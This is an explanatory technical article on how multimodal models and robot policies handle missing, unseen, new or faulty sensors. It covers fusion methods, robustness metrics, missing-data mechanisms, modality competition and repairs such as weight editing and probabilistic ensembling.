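# How multimodal agents cope with missing, new and faulty sensors

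## What can change about an agent's sensors between training and use

A multimodal agent is a computer system that acts or answers using several kinds of input at once. Driving software combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Assistants built on language models accept text, pictures, sound and video, and robots add touch and the positions of their own joints. Engineers train such a system on recordings from a particular set of sensors. The sensor input it gets in use is often different, because a cable breaks, a customer buys other hardware or the sun shines into a lens, and performance then tends to drop. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 354 papers on missing inputs alone in *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality*.

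### One robot, five changes

A robot arm that clears a kitchen table might have four inputs: a scene (third-person) camera on a fixed mount, a wrist camera that moves with the gripper, sensors for its own joint angles and gripper position (proprioception), and a written instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns these inputs into the next few movements. Each movement changes what the cameras record next, so the arm works in a closed loop. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the wrist camera as capturing detail near the gripper and third-person cameras as giving the broader view.

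A missing modality is an input that was present in training but delivers nothing in use, as when the wrist camera's plug works loose and no more pictures arrive. In the clearest case, which Jiang and colleagues call "hard missing", the stream stops and the policy receives an availability flag of 0. Wu and colleagues cite NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, whose inclinometer (a tilt sensor) failed after extreme temperature cycles, so NASA had to patch the start-up of its navigation software.

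Even when no sensor breaks, a robot may have to use a combination of sensors that never appeared together in training. Suppose one laboratory recorded the scene camera and the joints, another recorded the joints and the wrist camera, and the finished robot has all three. No training sample contains both cameras. *Learning Unseen Modality Interaction* (Zhang, Doughty and Snoek, 2023) formalized this problem. The model learns from samples with the input sets $\mathcal{M}_1$ and $\mathcal{M}_2$ and has to predict from their union, which no training sample contains. Earlier methods for missing inputs needed at least some complete samples to learn how the inputs relate to one another.

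The third change is a new type of sensor. For example, the owner might add a thermal camera when the task model has no training data from any thermal camera. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Modality Generalization*, define this case as training on K modalities and testing on another, the (K + 1)th. They distinguish a weak form, in which an existing encoder maps the new modality into a feature space shared with the old ones, from a strong form, in which no such encoder exists.

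A sensor can also keep reporting but give wrong readings. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes for cameras, lidar and radar into hardware (dead pixels, a weakening laser), environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Calibration is the easiest to underrate, since a camera knocked out of position still takes good pictures. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that the average success rate of π0.5, a widely used VLA, fell by 16 percentage points when a simulated robot's cameras were moved to positions outside the training set.

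Finally, the robot moves to another kitchen with different cupboards and lamps. Its sensors still work as specified, but all the pictures differ from those it was trained on.

The last two changes are hard to separate in practice. Fog, for example, alters the scene and also scatters a lidar's pulses, which makes its readings false. Safety engineers divide such problems between two standards. ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail, and Possenti and colleagues put hardware, calibration and software problems in this category. Weather and glare fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from equipment that has no fault but isn't good enough for the conditions.

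The distinction between missing and wrong data is similarly blurred. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a worker's hand over the lens gives a black picture, while a communication failure may leave the last picture in place. In both cases the camera has stopped informing the robot, but the policy still receives an image, with nothing to mark it as worthless. In the paper's simulations, robots succeeded less often with frozen pictures than with black ones.

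### Encoders and fusion

Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, define a modality as "a way in which a natural phenomenon is perceived or expressed". In engineering, it is a kind of input with its own format and statistics. Text comes as characters and video as frames, and modalities also differ in information content, noise and relevance to a given task. Most systems therefore give each modality its own encoder, the part of the model that turns raw input into features (a list of numbers). Fusion is the step that combines the modalities.

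A system with three very different sensors illustrates the possible changes. *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition* (Mohamady, Burchard and Van Laerhoven, 2026) uses 61 hours of recordings from 20 people who wore motion sensors, a microphone and a humidity sensor while they washed dishes, brushed their teeth and did other chores. The motion sensors take 50 readings a second, the microphone 44,100 and the humidity sensor one.

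Early fusion joins the raw readings into one long input before any encoder has worked on them. It assumes that the readings share a time scale, which these plainly do not. Mohamady and colleagues therefore ran one encoder per sensor, each with an output of 128 numbers, and compared ways of fusing the results. The simplest is to lay the three outputs end to end and pass all 384 numbers to a shared classifier. Late fusion waits until each modality has its own classifier and its own prediction $p_i$, and then combines the predictions, for instance as a weighted sum:

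$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Some writers also call the end-to-end version "late", but below, late fusion means only combining predictions. Late fusion cannot learn interactions between the features, such as that humid air together with a repetitive arm movement points to dishwashing more strongly than either signal does alone.

Cross-attention goes furthest in the other direction. Features of one modality serve as queries Q, features of another as keys K and values V, and the output is

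$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where d is the length of a query. In words: each piece of the first modality scores every piece of the second for relevance and takes a weighted average of them. With three modalities and both directions for every pair, that makes six such streams per layer. Between these designs lies gated fusion, which computes from all the inputs how much weight each one gets. It came out best in the comparison, with a macro F1 score (an accuracy measure that counts every activity equally) of 0.82, against 0.76 for the end-to-end baseline.

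Each design handles a missing sensor differently. Late fusion can drop that sensor's term and rescale the remaining weights. The end-to-end design still needs something to fill 128 of its 384 slots. Cross-attention needs a mask, or its queries will average over whatever filler replaces the missing input. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) represents the missing input with a null symbol, ⊥, and lists three ways to build it: a masking token, a stream of zeros, or a learned placeholder.

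### Availability patterns

Number the inputs from 1 to M. The robot's two cameras are strictly one modality, colour images, but they can fail separately, so each counts as an input of its own. An availability pattern is a list $m = (m_1, \dots, m_M)$ in which $m_i$ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. The model receives $x_i$ in the first case and ⊥ in the second. Patterns follow one distribution in training, $P_{\text{train}}(m)$, and another in use, $P_{\text{use}}(m)$. With s for the true state of the scene, the five changes look like this:

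| Change | Kitchen robot | What differs between training and use |
|---|---|---|
| Missing modality | wrist camera unplugged | $P_{\text{use}}$ favours patterns with a 0 where training had a 1 |
| Unseen combination | both cameras, from two laboratories' data | $P_{\text{train}}(m) = 0$ for the pattern in use, though each input in it occurred in training |
| Unseen modality | thermal camera added | M grows to M + 1 |
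| Corrupted sensor | frozen or displaced camera | $p(x_i \mid s)$, for the affected input |
| Joint shift | another kitchen | $p(s)$, and with it every input |

In the bottom two rows the pattern itself stays the same, so a flag that records only presence or absence gives no warning.

The flag helps a good deal in the top row's case. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, studied data in which only the mechanism behind the gaps changes between training and use. They prove that if the model receives the flags, the problem reduces to covariate shift, a well-studied case in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer does not. Without flags, when values go unreported at random, that relation changes too, and the linear predictor that fits the training data best can do arbitrarily worse in use than always guessing the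 average.

A scene camera, joint sensors and a wrist camera can be used in seven combinations: each alone, three different pairs, or all three together. The two laboratories supplied two of the pairs, the scene camera with the joint sensors and the joint sensors with the wrist camera, which leaves five combinations uncovered. Three of these are single sensors, which appeared within the supplied pairs and belong to the missing-modality problem. The other two include both cameras, with or without the joint sensors. No amount of extra data from either laboratory would cover them, because neither has samples from both cameras at the same time.

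An agent with $M$ inputs has $2^M - 1$ possible non-empty sets of available inputs, so four inputs give 15 sets and ten give 1,023. One family of methods in the survey by Wu and colleagues trains a separate model for every set, which is feasible for seven sets but impractical for a thousand. The available inputs can also change during a task. When Jiang and colleagues train a policy to handle camera loss, they sample loss patterns from a distribution over time that includes both permanent and intermittent dropouts.

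### Measuring the loss

Three quantities recur in the literature, and we can define them with some invented scores. Suppose a policy trained with both cameras succeeds in 90 of 100 test scenes when both work, and in 70 when the scene camera is off. A second policy, trained without a scene camera, succeeds in 80.

The missing-modality gap is the first policy's score with all inputs on minus its score with one input off, or 90 − 70 = 20. The unimodal gap is the specialist's score minus the first policy's score on the same reduced inputs, or 80 − 70 = 10. (The name comes from two-input systems, where the specialist has a single modality.) The difference between the two gaps is 90 − 80 = 10, which is what the scene camera adds for a policy built to use it. So in this example, half of the drop comes from lost information and half from having trained with a camera that is no longer there.

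Models trained on text and images often do worse without the images than models trained on text alone. Sui and colleagues tested this on 27 pairings of model design and dataset, removing the image at test time. In 26 of them, the full model with both inputs scored highest, followed by the text-only model and then the full model without its image. The missing-modality gap averaged 4.74 F1 points but ranged from 0.08 to 20.29, so the average is a poor guide to any one system.

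Retention is the share of performance that the policy keeps. The crude version divides the two scores, which gives 70/90, or 78%. Jiang and colleagues use a stricter version, rerunning only the scenes that the policy solved with all cameras and counting how many it still solves. If it still solves 66 of the 90 (another invented figure), retention is 73%. The other four of the 70 successes came in scenes that the policy had failed with all cameras, so they are not evidence of robustness. Gap and retention can rank policies differently. A weak policy that falls from 40 scenes to 30 has half the gap of the first policy but slightly lower crude retention, at 75%.

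### Random failures and failures that come with the situation

All of these numbers come from tests in which an experimenter switches a sensor off. Real sensors often fail for a reason, and that reason may also make the task harder. In the invented example, 90 of the 100 scenes might have ordinary light and 10 strong glare. With the scene camera off, the policy might clear 67 of the ordinary scenes but only 3 of those with glare, because reflections on the worktop also degrade the wrist camera's images. The total is still 70. But if the scene camera fails only in glare, a robot that has lost it will succeed 30% of the time. A random switch-off test averages success over all situations, weighted by $P(s)$, but the user needs the average over situations in which the sensor really fails, weighted by $P(s \mid m_i = 0)$.

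Depth cameras can become unreliable around reflective or transparent surfaces. The navigation system in *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) can still overlook obstacles when large mirrors, wet floors or glass façades fill most of the view. It marks doubtful regions as unknown and slows the robot to 0.15 metres per second once the share of low-reliability regions passes 40%.

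Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by which data go missing, and *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a car that has video and lidar. If the lidar fails by pure chance, its data are missing completely at random. If it fails in extreme weather and the video shows the weather, they are missing at random, which means, despite the name, that the failure depends only on recorded information. If it fails because of the temperature, which no sensor recorded, they are missing not at random. In the last two cases, removing incomplete recordings leaves too few of the hard situations in the dataset, or none. In the kitchen example, this would leave the 90 ordinary scenes, and a tester would measure a success rate of 67/90, or 74%, for a robot whose actual rate is 30%.

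The same filter distorts judgements about which sensor is more useful. Choi and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of random bits, with each pair's logical AND (1 only if both bits are 1) as the value to predict. The bits are equally useful by symmetry, and their AUROC scores (the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing) were 0.83 and 0.84. Then they hid the second bit in half of the samples, at a rate that depended on the first bit. On the complete samples, the first bit scored 0.66 and the second 0.93.

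These figures fit a filter that keeps 80% of the samples whose first bit is 1 and 20% of the rest (the formula printed in the paper swaps the two rates, but its results match this reading). The filter raises the share of negative samples whose first bit is 1 from one in three to two in three, which makes a first bit of 1 a much poorer sign of a positive answer. Weighting each kept sample by the inverse of its chance of being kept, here 1/0.8 = 1.25 or 1/0.2 = 5, corrects for this. With weights of this kind, the scores returned to 0.83 and 0.85.

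The correction works only if every kind of situation has some complete samples and the cause of the failure was recorded. Weighting cannot restore a situation that has no complete samples. If heat makes the lidar fail and nobody logged the temperature, the weights cannot be computed.

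## Why losing a sensor costs more than the information it carried

In the invented scores for the kitchen robot, the information lost with the scene camera accounted for only half of the drop. The other half was avoidable, and a two-sensor calculation, simple enough to check by hand, shows how such a drop arises.

### One signal, two noisy readings

Let s be a signal with mean 0 and variance 1, for instance the distance from the gripper to a cup, measured from its average value. Two sensors report $x_1 = s + e_1$ and $x_2 = s + e_2$. The noise terms are independent of each other and of s, and each has variance 0.5. An estimate $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ then has the mean squared error

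$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + 0.5\,w_1^2 + 0.5\,w_2^2.$$

The first term comes from the part of the signal that is missing from the estimate, and the other two come from noise. The error is smallest at $w_1 = w_2 = 0.4$, where it equals 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.20.

When the second sensor fails, the software replaces its reading with zero. The estimate becomes $0.4\,x_1$, with an error of 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44. An engineer designing for one sensor would have chosen a weight of 2/3, for an error of 0.33. So the error rises by 0.24, of which 0.13 comes from losing the second sensor's information and 0.11 from using weights chosen for two sensors. This 0.11 is the unimodal gap, with the sign reversed because a lower error is better.

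The usual remedy in late fusion is to rescale the remaining weight so that the total stays at 0.8. This lowers the error to 0.36, which removes three quarters of the avoidable error. The rest remains because a single noisy reading should get less weight than the average of two.

Filling in zero for the missing reading does relatively little harm here because zero is the sensor's average reading. Filling in another constant $c$ raises the error to $0.44 + 0.16c^2$. With $c = 2$, the error is 1.08, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring both sensors and always answering 0.

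### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

How much of a loss is avoidable depends on how the sensors share their information. Partial information decomposition is a way to describe this. It splits what two inputs reveal about an answer Y into a redundant part R that either input supplies, unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$ that only one of them supplies, and a synergistic part S that appears only when both are present:

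$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2,\qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which an input reduces uncertainty about the answer. The three equations have four unknowns, so solving them also requires a definition of R, and researchers have proposed several.

Coin flips illustrate the differences. If both inputs are copies of one flip and Y is that flip, the information is redundant, and losing one input removes no information about Y. If the inputs are separate flips and Y is the pair, each input holds one unique bit, which is lost with it. If Y is only whether two separate flips differ, neither flip alone provides any information about Y, but the two together determine it. This information is synergistic, and losing either input removes all of it.

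An agent can therefore recover only the redundant part of what a lost sensor contributed. No training method or reconstruction can bring back the rest, because the remaining inputs do not contain it.

If the signal and noise are normally distributed, each noisy reading carries 0.79 bits about s, and the two together carry 1.16. A common definition sets the redundant information R to the smaller of the two single-sensor amounts. By that definition, 0.79 bits are redundant, none are unique and 0.37 are synergistic. The synergy arises even though both sensors measure the same thing, because averaging out the noise takes two readings. The estimator that fills in zero for the missing reading cannot recover the 0.37 bits. Its avoidable error comes from making poor use of the remaining 0.79.

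Real datasets differ a great deal in how much a model can learn from one input alone. The makers of Hateful Memes, a collection of 10,000 captioned pictures, added harmless examples so that neither the picture nor the caption would be enough to spot hate speech. *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer called ViLT on this dataset. ViLT reached an AUROC of 70.2 with both inputs, but only 56.3 with pictures alone and 58.3 with captions alone. Guessing gives 50. A model that loses the pictures in this dataset therefore has little useful information left, however well its builders prepared it.

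### How one input comes to dominate

Training can make a system rely on its sensors far less evenly than weights of 0.4 and 0.4 would. The first sign of trouble appeared in systems with no sensors missing. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained video classifiers on Kinetics, about 260,000 clips showing 400 human actions. A network that used only the pictures classified 72.6% of the validation clips correctly. Accuracy fell to 71.4% with sound added, 71.3% with optical flow (the motion between frames) added, and 70.0% with both.

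This is odd, because the larger network could match the smaller one by giving the sound no weight, but ordinary training did not find that solution. The joint network did better than the picture network on its training clips and worse on new ones, so it had overfitted, and the sound-only network overfitted most. Wang and colleagues then gave each modality its own loss, weighted in proportion to $G/O^2$, where G is the improvement on held-out clips and O is the growth in overfitting. With this method, pictures and sound together reached 75.8%, so the sound did carry useful information that ordinary joint training had failed to extract.

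The result also shows a weakness in splitting a loss by subtraction. Subtracting the specialist's score from the full score would imply that the sound in the first network carried −1.2 points of information. The difference measures how much a particular training run gained from an input, which is only a proxy for how much information the input contains.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, worked out for a simplified network why one encoder can stay weak. Each of two modalities passes through a single layer, and the network adds up the results. Let Γ measure how well an encoder has lined up with the feature that it should detect. Early in training, Γ grows roughly as

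$$\Gamma_{t+1} = \Gamma_t + \eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3,$$

where η is the learning rate and A is roughly constant. Growth of this kind turns a small head start into a large one. With q = 3 and the other constants set to 1, 1/Γ falls by about 1 per unit of time. An encoder that starts at 0.010 therefore reaches 1 after 99 units. By then, an encoder that started at 0.008 has only got to 1/(125 − 99), or 0.038.

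Once the leading encoder is strong, the network classifies its training data almost without error. The loss then produces only small gradients, so the other encoder stays near its random starting point. Which encoder leads can differ by class and depends partly on the random starting values, so a modality with a much weaker signal occasionally leads. The proof assumes that either modality alone is enough to classify nearly all samples, so it applies to modalities that carry redundant information.

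With K classes, the theorem guarantees that the losing encoder has an error of at least 1/K when used alone. This is a weaker result than Huang and colleagues suggest by comparing it to random guessing, which has an error of 1 − 1/K. The bound is still far above the error of an encoder trained alone, which in their setting shrinks faster than 1/K as K grows.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured how unevenly the two branches of a hand-gesture recognition network depend on each other. One branch processes colour images, the other processes depth images, and the two exchange signals. The researchers replaced the signal each branch receives from the other with its average over the training data. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy, while the depth branch lost 1%. They hypothesize that a network comes to rely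 on whichever modality it learns from fastest. An algorithm that evened out the learning speeds improved performance on three datasets.

In the two-sensor example, the extreme case is an estimator with weights 2/3 and 0, which ignores the second sensor. Its error is 0.33 whether or not the second sensor works. When the first sensor fails, the error rises to 1.00, although an estimator using only the second sensor could achieve 0.33. A tester who removed only the second sensor would conclude that the system was perfectly robust.

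### A blank that the model has never seen

Competition explains why losing the favoured input reduces performance so much, but not why losing the less-used input reduces it too. One possible cause is the placeholder that replaces the missing input. In the linear estimator, a zero drops out of the sum. A deep network, however, turns an all-black picture or an empty text into features like any other input, and if it was trained only on complete samples, its later layers have not learned to ignore those features.

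Transformers seem well placed to avoid this, since a mask can make their attention layers ignore missing inputs. To test whether this makes them robust, Ma and colleagues trained ViLT on complete pairs of text and images, then deleted the text from 70% of the test samples.

| Dataset and measure | Complete test data | 30% of texts left | Trained and tested on images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb: film genres from poster and plot (macro F1) | 55.3 | 31.2 | 35.0 |
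| Food-101: dishes from photo and text (accuracy) | 91.9 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes (AUROC) | 70.2 | 60.2 | 56.3 |

On the first two datasets, the multimodal model had every picture and almost a third of the texts, yet it did worse than a model trained only on pictures. Lost information cannot explain this, because the multimodal model still had more information than the picture-only model. On Hateful Memes, where the inputs depend on each other most, the available texts were enough to keep the multimodal model ahead.

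The depth at which the network combined its inputs also mattered, but no depth was best everywhere. With 30% of the texts left, fusion in the last layer beat fusion in the first by 69.1 to 65.9 on Food-101 and lost by 57.8 to 60.2 on Hateful Memes. Ma and colleagues therefore trained on complete and single-input versions of each sample together and let an algorithm search for the best fusion depth. With only 10% of the texts left, this combination raised the MM-IMDb score from 23.1 to 37.3, whereas either part alone gave 22.6 or less. (The exact values need some caution. Another table in the paper gives 35.0 for the ordinary model with no text at all, which would make some text worse than none.)

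### Text-and-image models without the image

Sui and colleagues made the broadest measurements so far, testing nine model designs on each of three yes-or-no tasks, for a total of 27 settings. The tasks were Hateful Memes, SNLI-VE (does a picture support or contradict a sentence?) and IU-XRay (chest X-rays with radiology reports). Six of the designs fuse the features of separate encoders by joining them end to end, by gating or by cross-attention, with each method tested at two encoder sizes. Two more follow CLIP, which encodes text and images separately and combines them only at the end. The last is BLIP-2, a vision-language model.

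The missing-modality gap in the full results can be split as in the two-sensor example. Without its image, the multimodal model scored lower than the text-only model in all 27 settings, by 3.31 points on average. The average missing-modality gap was 4.74 points, so about 70% of it was avoidable in principle.

The gap varied widely between tasks, averaging 2.0 points on Hateful Memes, 3.1 on IU-XRay and 9.1 on SNLI-VE. In six settings the text-only model led by less than half a point, which is about the spread between repeated runs. Cross-attention with the smaller encoders had the largest gap, 20.29 points on SNLI-VE. With the larger encoders, the gap for the same fusion method was 6.02 points, though its full score was lower (79.71 against 86.64).

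Sui and colleagues also removed the text instead of the image from the smaller cross-attention model's input. In the table, "lost information" is the full score minus the specialist's score, and "reliance" is the unimodal gap.

| Input removed | Task | Both inputs | Specialist | Multimodal model, input missing | Lost information | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Hateful Memes | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 | 0.41 | 10.78 |
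| Image | IU-XRay | 84.57 | 80.97 | 80.00 | 3.60 | 0.97 |
| Image | SNLI-VE | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
| Text | Hateful Memes | 68.82 | 66.58 | 63.32 | 2.24 | 3.26 |
| Text | IU-XRay | 84.57 | 75.32 | 73.58 | 9.25 | 1.74 |
| Text | SNLI-VE | 86.64 | 68.74 | 64.48 | 17.90 | 4.26 |

On SNLI-VE, performance drops without the text mainly because the model loses the information it carried. When the image is missing, most of the drop occurs because the model has learned to rely on it, even though the image added less than five points to what was possible with the text alone.

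Two features of these tasks make the scores harder to interpret. First, a text-only model scores almost 82 on SNLI-VE, which tests whether a sentence fits a picture, without seeing the picture. The wording of the sentences reveals many of the answers, a known flaw of the dataset, so the image looks less informative than it would in a cleaner test. Second, a model can get a high F1 score without using its input. On a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of both answers, a model that always says yes scores 67, and all but one of the 27 Hateful Memes scores (nine designs, three conditions each) are within three points of that. If that test set is roughly balanced, most of the differences between its scores mean little.

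The ordering does hold in a less suspect case. On A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice test of questions about pictures, one of the larger cross-attention models answered 50.79% correctly with both inputs and 38.94% without the picture, while a text-only model reached 47.17%. When the model received pictures from other questions, it scored 39.85%, about as badly as with none. In a linear estimator, a realistic but wrong reading does more harm than a neutral zero because it adds noise. Here the blank input did about as much damage as a wrong picture, which hints that the blank itself disturbs the network, but the experiment was not designed to separate the two effects.

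Sui and colleagues tried OGM-GE, a method that balances the modalities during training and should help if competition in training is the main cause. In all nine settings they tested, scores fell both without the image and with both inputs. A plausible reason is that text is usually the stronger input in these tasks, so balancing holds back learning from the input that remains when the image is missing. They also had to adapt the method to some of the designs, which may have weakened it.

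### Rotated weights and a one-layer repair

Sui and colleagues looked for the reliance inside the models. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, which the singular value decomposition factors into three matrices, $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, Σ holds the strength of the response to each, and the columns of U are the resulting output directions. The few input directions with the strongest responses span a subspace, which is roughly the part of the input that most affects the layer's output. They compared this subspace in each multimodal model with the one in a text-only model of the same design, and measured the difference as a set of angles, from 0° for a shared direction to 90° for an entirely different one.

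In the layers that mix text and image, the mean angle rose with the missing-modality gap. The correlation was 0.91 over the 27 settings after each family of designs was put on a common scale. In the cross-attention model that lost 20.29 points, one mixing layer turned by 16° and the final classifier by only 2°.

This correlation alone is weak evidence about reliance. The gap it uses is the total loss, including the part due to missing information. In a task that depends more on pictures, the mixing layers would rotate further and a missing picture would do more damage, even if the rotation didn't cause the damage. The 27 points also come from only three datasets. Rotation is not harmful everywhere, since some of the largest angles occur in layers that process only the image and have no effect once it is gone.

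The paper's repair, Geodesic Unlearning, goes a step further by changing the weights. It works on a finished model and needs a matching text-only model for reference:

1. Score each candidate layer by its angle plus a measure of how far the wrongly classified samples have drifted to the wrong side at that layer, and pick the highest.
2. Split the layer's matrix into its eight strongest components and a remainder R.
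3. Turn the eight input directions 75% of the way towards those of the text-only model, along the shortest path, which gives V′.
4. Put the matrix back together as $W' = R + U\Sigma V'^{\top}$ and leave all other layers alone.

On the smaller cross-attention model, the edit raised the score without images from 57.63 to 60.88 on Hateful Memes, from 80.00 to 81.41 on IU-XRay and from 66.35 to 74.41 on SNLI-VE. This closed 30% of the gap to the specialist on Hateful Memes and 52% on SNLI-VE, and the edited model matched the specialist on IU-XRay. Scores with both inputs fell by 1.27, 0.13 and 0.11 points. For SNLI-VE, training the text-only reference took half an hour and the edit then took about five minutes.

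Changing only the direction of one layer's weights removed part of the loss. This is causal evidence that the direction matters in this model, which the correlation could not provide. The choice of layer also mattered. On IU-XRay, this edit gained 1.41 points, while edits to two other layers gained 0.34 and 0.72.

The evidence that rotation is the main cause is much weaker. BLIP-2 lost 11.08 points on SNLI-VE, and the edit regained only 0.01. Retraining on both complete samples and samples with blank images raised scores by 13.57 points for the cross-attention model and 4.41 for BLIP-2, though their scores with both inputs fell by 0.94 and 0.53 points. These gains would be expected if much of the loss came from a lack of blank images in training, but retraining changes all the weights, so it cannot isolate that cause.

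One control result is hard to reconcile with the geometric explanation. Sui and colleagues also moved the same directions towards the same target along a straight line instead of the shortest arc. By the paper's formula, the two edits leave any given direction at most about 4° apart, and only 0.02° apart for an angle of 16°. On SNLI-VE, however, the straight-line version scored 66.84 and the arc 74.41. The paper attributes the gap to the path, but such a small difference in direction seems unlikely to account for a gap of more than seven points. Until someone explains or replicates this result, the evidence that the edit helps is stronger than the evidence for why.

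All of these experiments use two modalities, text and images, and the model either classifies the input or chooses among given answers. The missing input is unavailable for the whole test. A robot, by contrast, may have five inputs, lose one halfway through a task and then act on what it still senses.

### When a second modality helps with one-input tasks

Other researchers have reported the opposite, that a model trained on several modalities beats a specialist on the specialist's only input. *A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (Lu, 2023) proves that this can happen and states the conditions.

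Lu's procedure learns a predictor f(x, y) from labelled samples. It also learns a map g, which estimates y from x, using a much larger set of unlabelled pairs. In use, the system receives only x and outputs f(x, g(x)), so the estimate g(x) always replaces the missing input.

Lu's example shows why a second input can help even if it is later missing. Suppose y = θx, where θ is unknown, and the answer is sin(1/y). A learner that sees both inputs can compute θ as y/x from a single sample. With only x and the answers, it has to infer θ from sin(1/(θx)), which oscillates ever faster as x approaches zero, and many wrong values of θ may fit the data.

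For T tasks with n labelled and m unlabelled samples each, and for classes of functions of ordinary complexity, the theorem bounds the extra error, compared with the best predictor that has both real inputs, by roughly

$$\frac{c_1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{c_2 L}{\sqrt{mT}} + L\,\mathcal{R} + \frac{c_3}{\sqrt{nT}}.$$

The c's stand for constants and complexity terms. L limits how much a small change in the input can change the prediction, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the average error of the best available map from x to y. More data shrinks every term except $L\mathcal{R}$.

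Lu calls the first condition connection, meaning that some learnable map must predict the absent input well. If x and y are independent coin flips and the answer depends on y alone, no amount of data brings the error below one half, because y carries unique information. The second condition is heterogeneity, meaning that the task must be harder to learn from x alone than from both inputs. Lu proves that the difference can be large but doesn't show how common such cases are. The theorem also requires a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed L, and Lu concedes that fixing L is restrictive for deep networks.

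When the connection is perfect, x completely determines y, so losing y loses no information. The only use of y was to make learning easier. Most pairs of sensors are not perfectly connected. For the two noisy readings, the best prediction of the second from the first has an error variance of 0.83, compared with a total variance of 1.5.

So the theorem does not conflict with the measured losses, because the models in those experiments had no such map and received a blank. The experiments also don't show Lu's advantage. Even after retraining with blank images, all three designs that Sui and colleagues tested on SNLI-VE still scored 0.2 to 2.5 points below their text-only counterparts.

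## Combining sensors that were never seen together in training

Lu's procedure learns a map between two inputs from recordings that contain both. The kitchen robot's two laboratories have no recordings that combine its two cameras, because each laboratory filmed with only one of them.

In general, let the two labelled training sets cover the inputs $\mathcal{M}_1$ and $\mathcal{M}_2$, neither of which includes the other. With unlimited data, a learner could learn exactly how the answer $y$ depends on the inputs in $\mathcal{M}_1$ and how it depends on those in $\mathcal{M}_2$. But it needs to know how $y$ depends on all the inputs together, $p(y \mid x_{\mathcal{M}_1 \cup \mathcal{M}_2})$.

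This is the reverse of the missing-modality problem. The model receives more inputs in use than it had in any training sample, and the extra input may not help or may even lower the score. The problem also differs from adding a new type of sensor, because each of the robot's cameras has plenty of labelled samples, but no sample includes both.

Whether the separate datasets are enough depends on how the sensors' readings relate to each other once we know the answer.

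### Multiplying independent predictions

Suppose a colour camera gives a probability of 0.8 that there is a cup on the table, a depth camera gives 0.7, and half of all scenes contain a cup. Suppose also that the sensors are independent given the answer: if we know whether there is a cup, one reading reveals nothing more about the other. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y \mid x_1, x_2) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x_1)\,p(y \mid x_2)}{p(y)}.$$

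Because the prior is even, it cancels out. Multiplying the two cameras' predictions gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for "cup" and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for "no cup", so the probability of a cup is 0.56/0.62, or 0.90. Averaging the predictions gives 0.75, which is lower than the colour camera's 0.8 even though the depth camera's 0.7 is also evidence for a cup.

The prior affects the result when it isn't 50%. If 90% of scenes contain a cup, readings of 0.8 and 0.7 are both evidence against a cup because they are below 0.9, and the rule combines them to give 0.51.

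For the two noisy readings from the earlier calculation, the rule finds the best possible estimate. A laboratory with one sensor gives its reading a weight of 2/3 and gets an error of 1/3, or a precision (the inverse of the error) of 3. One unit of that precision comes from knowing in advance that s has variance 1. Both laboratories count this unit, so it must be subtracted once, which gives a combined precision of 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 and an error of 0.20. Each reading then gets a weight of 0.4, the same as an engineer with complete data would give it. Synergy is therefore not an obstacle in itself, since the rule recovers all 0.37 bits of it in these readings without any joint samples.

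The kitchen robot's laboratories also share an input. With b for the joint positions and a and c for the two cameras, the rule becomes

$$p(y \mid a, b, c) \propto \frac{p(y \mid a, b)\,p(y \mid b, c)}{p(y \mid b)},$$

provided that the cameras are independent given both the answer and the joint positions. The division keeps the joint positions from counting twice.

*Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) applied the product rule to pedestrian detection with a colour camera and a thermal camera. Each camera has its own detector, and combining them requires no paired training images. On KAIST, a standard dataset, the colour detector missed 18.67% of pedestrians and the thermal detector missed 18.99%, averaged over nine false-alarm rates. Averaging the two detectors' scores gave a miss rate of 19.42%, worse than either detector alone. Keeping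 only the higher score reduced it to 10.78%, and the product rule reduced it to 8.50%. A network trained on paired images to fuse the two cameras' features missed 14.48%.

Averaging did badly because the two detectors often find different people. A person found only by the colour detector, with a score of 0.85, keeps that score. A person found by both detectors, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70, gets an average of 0.75 and ranks lower, even though there is more evidence for them. The product rule raises the second person's score to 0.90.

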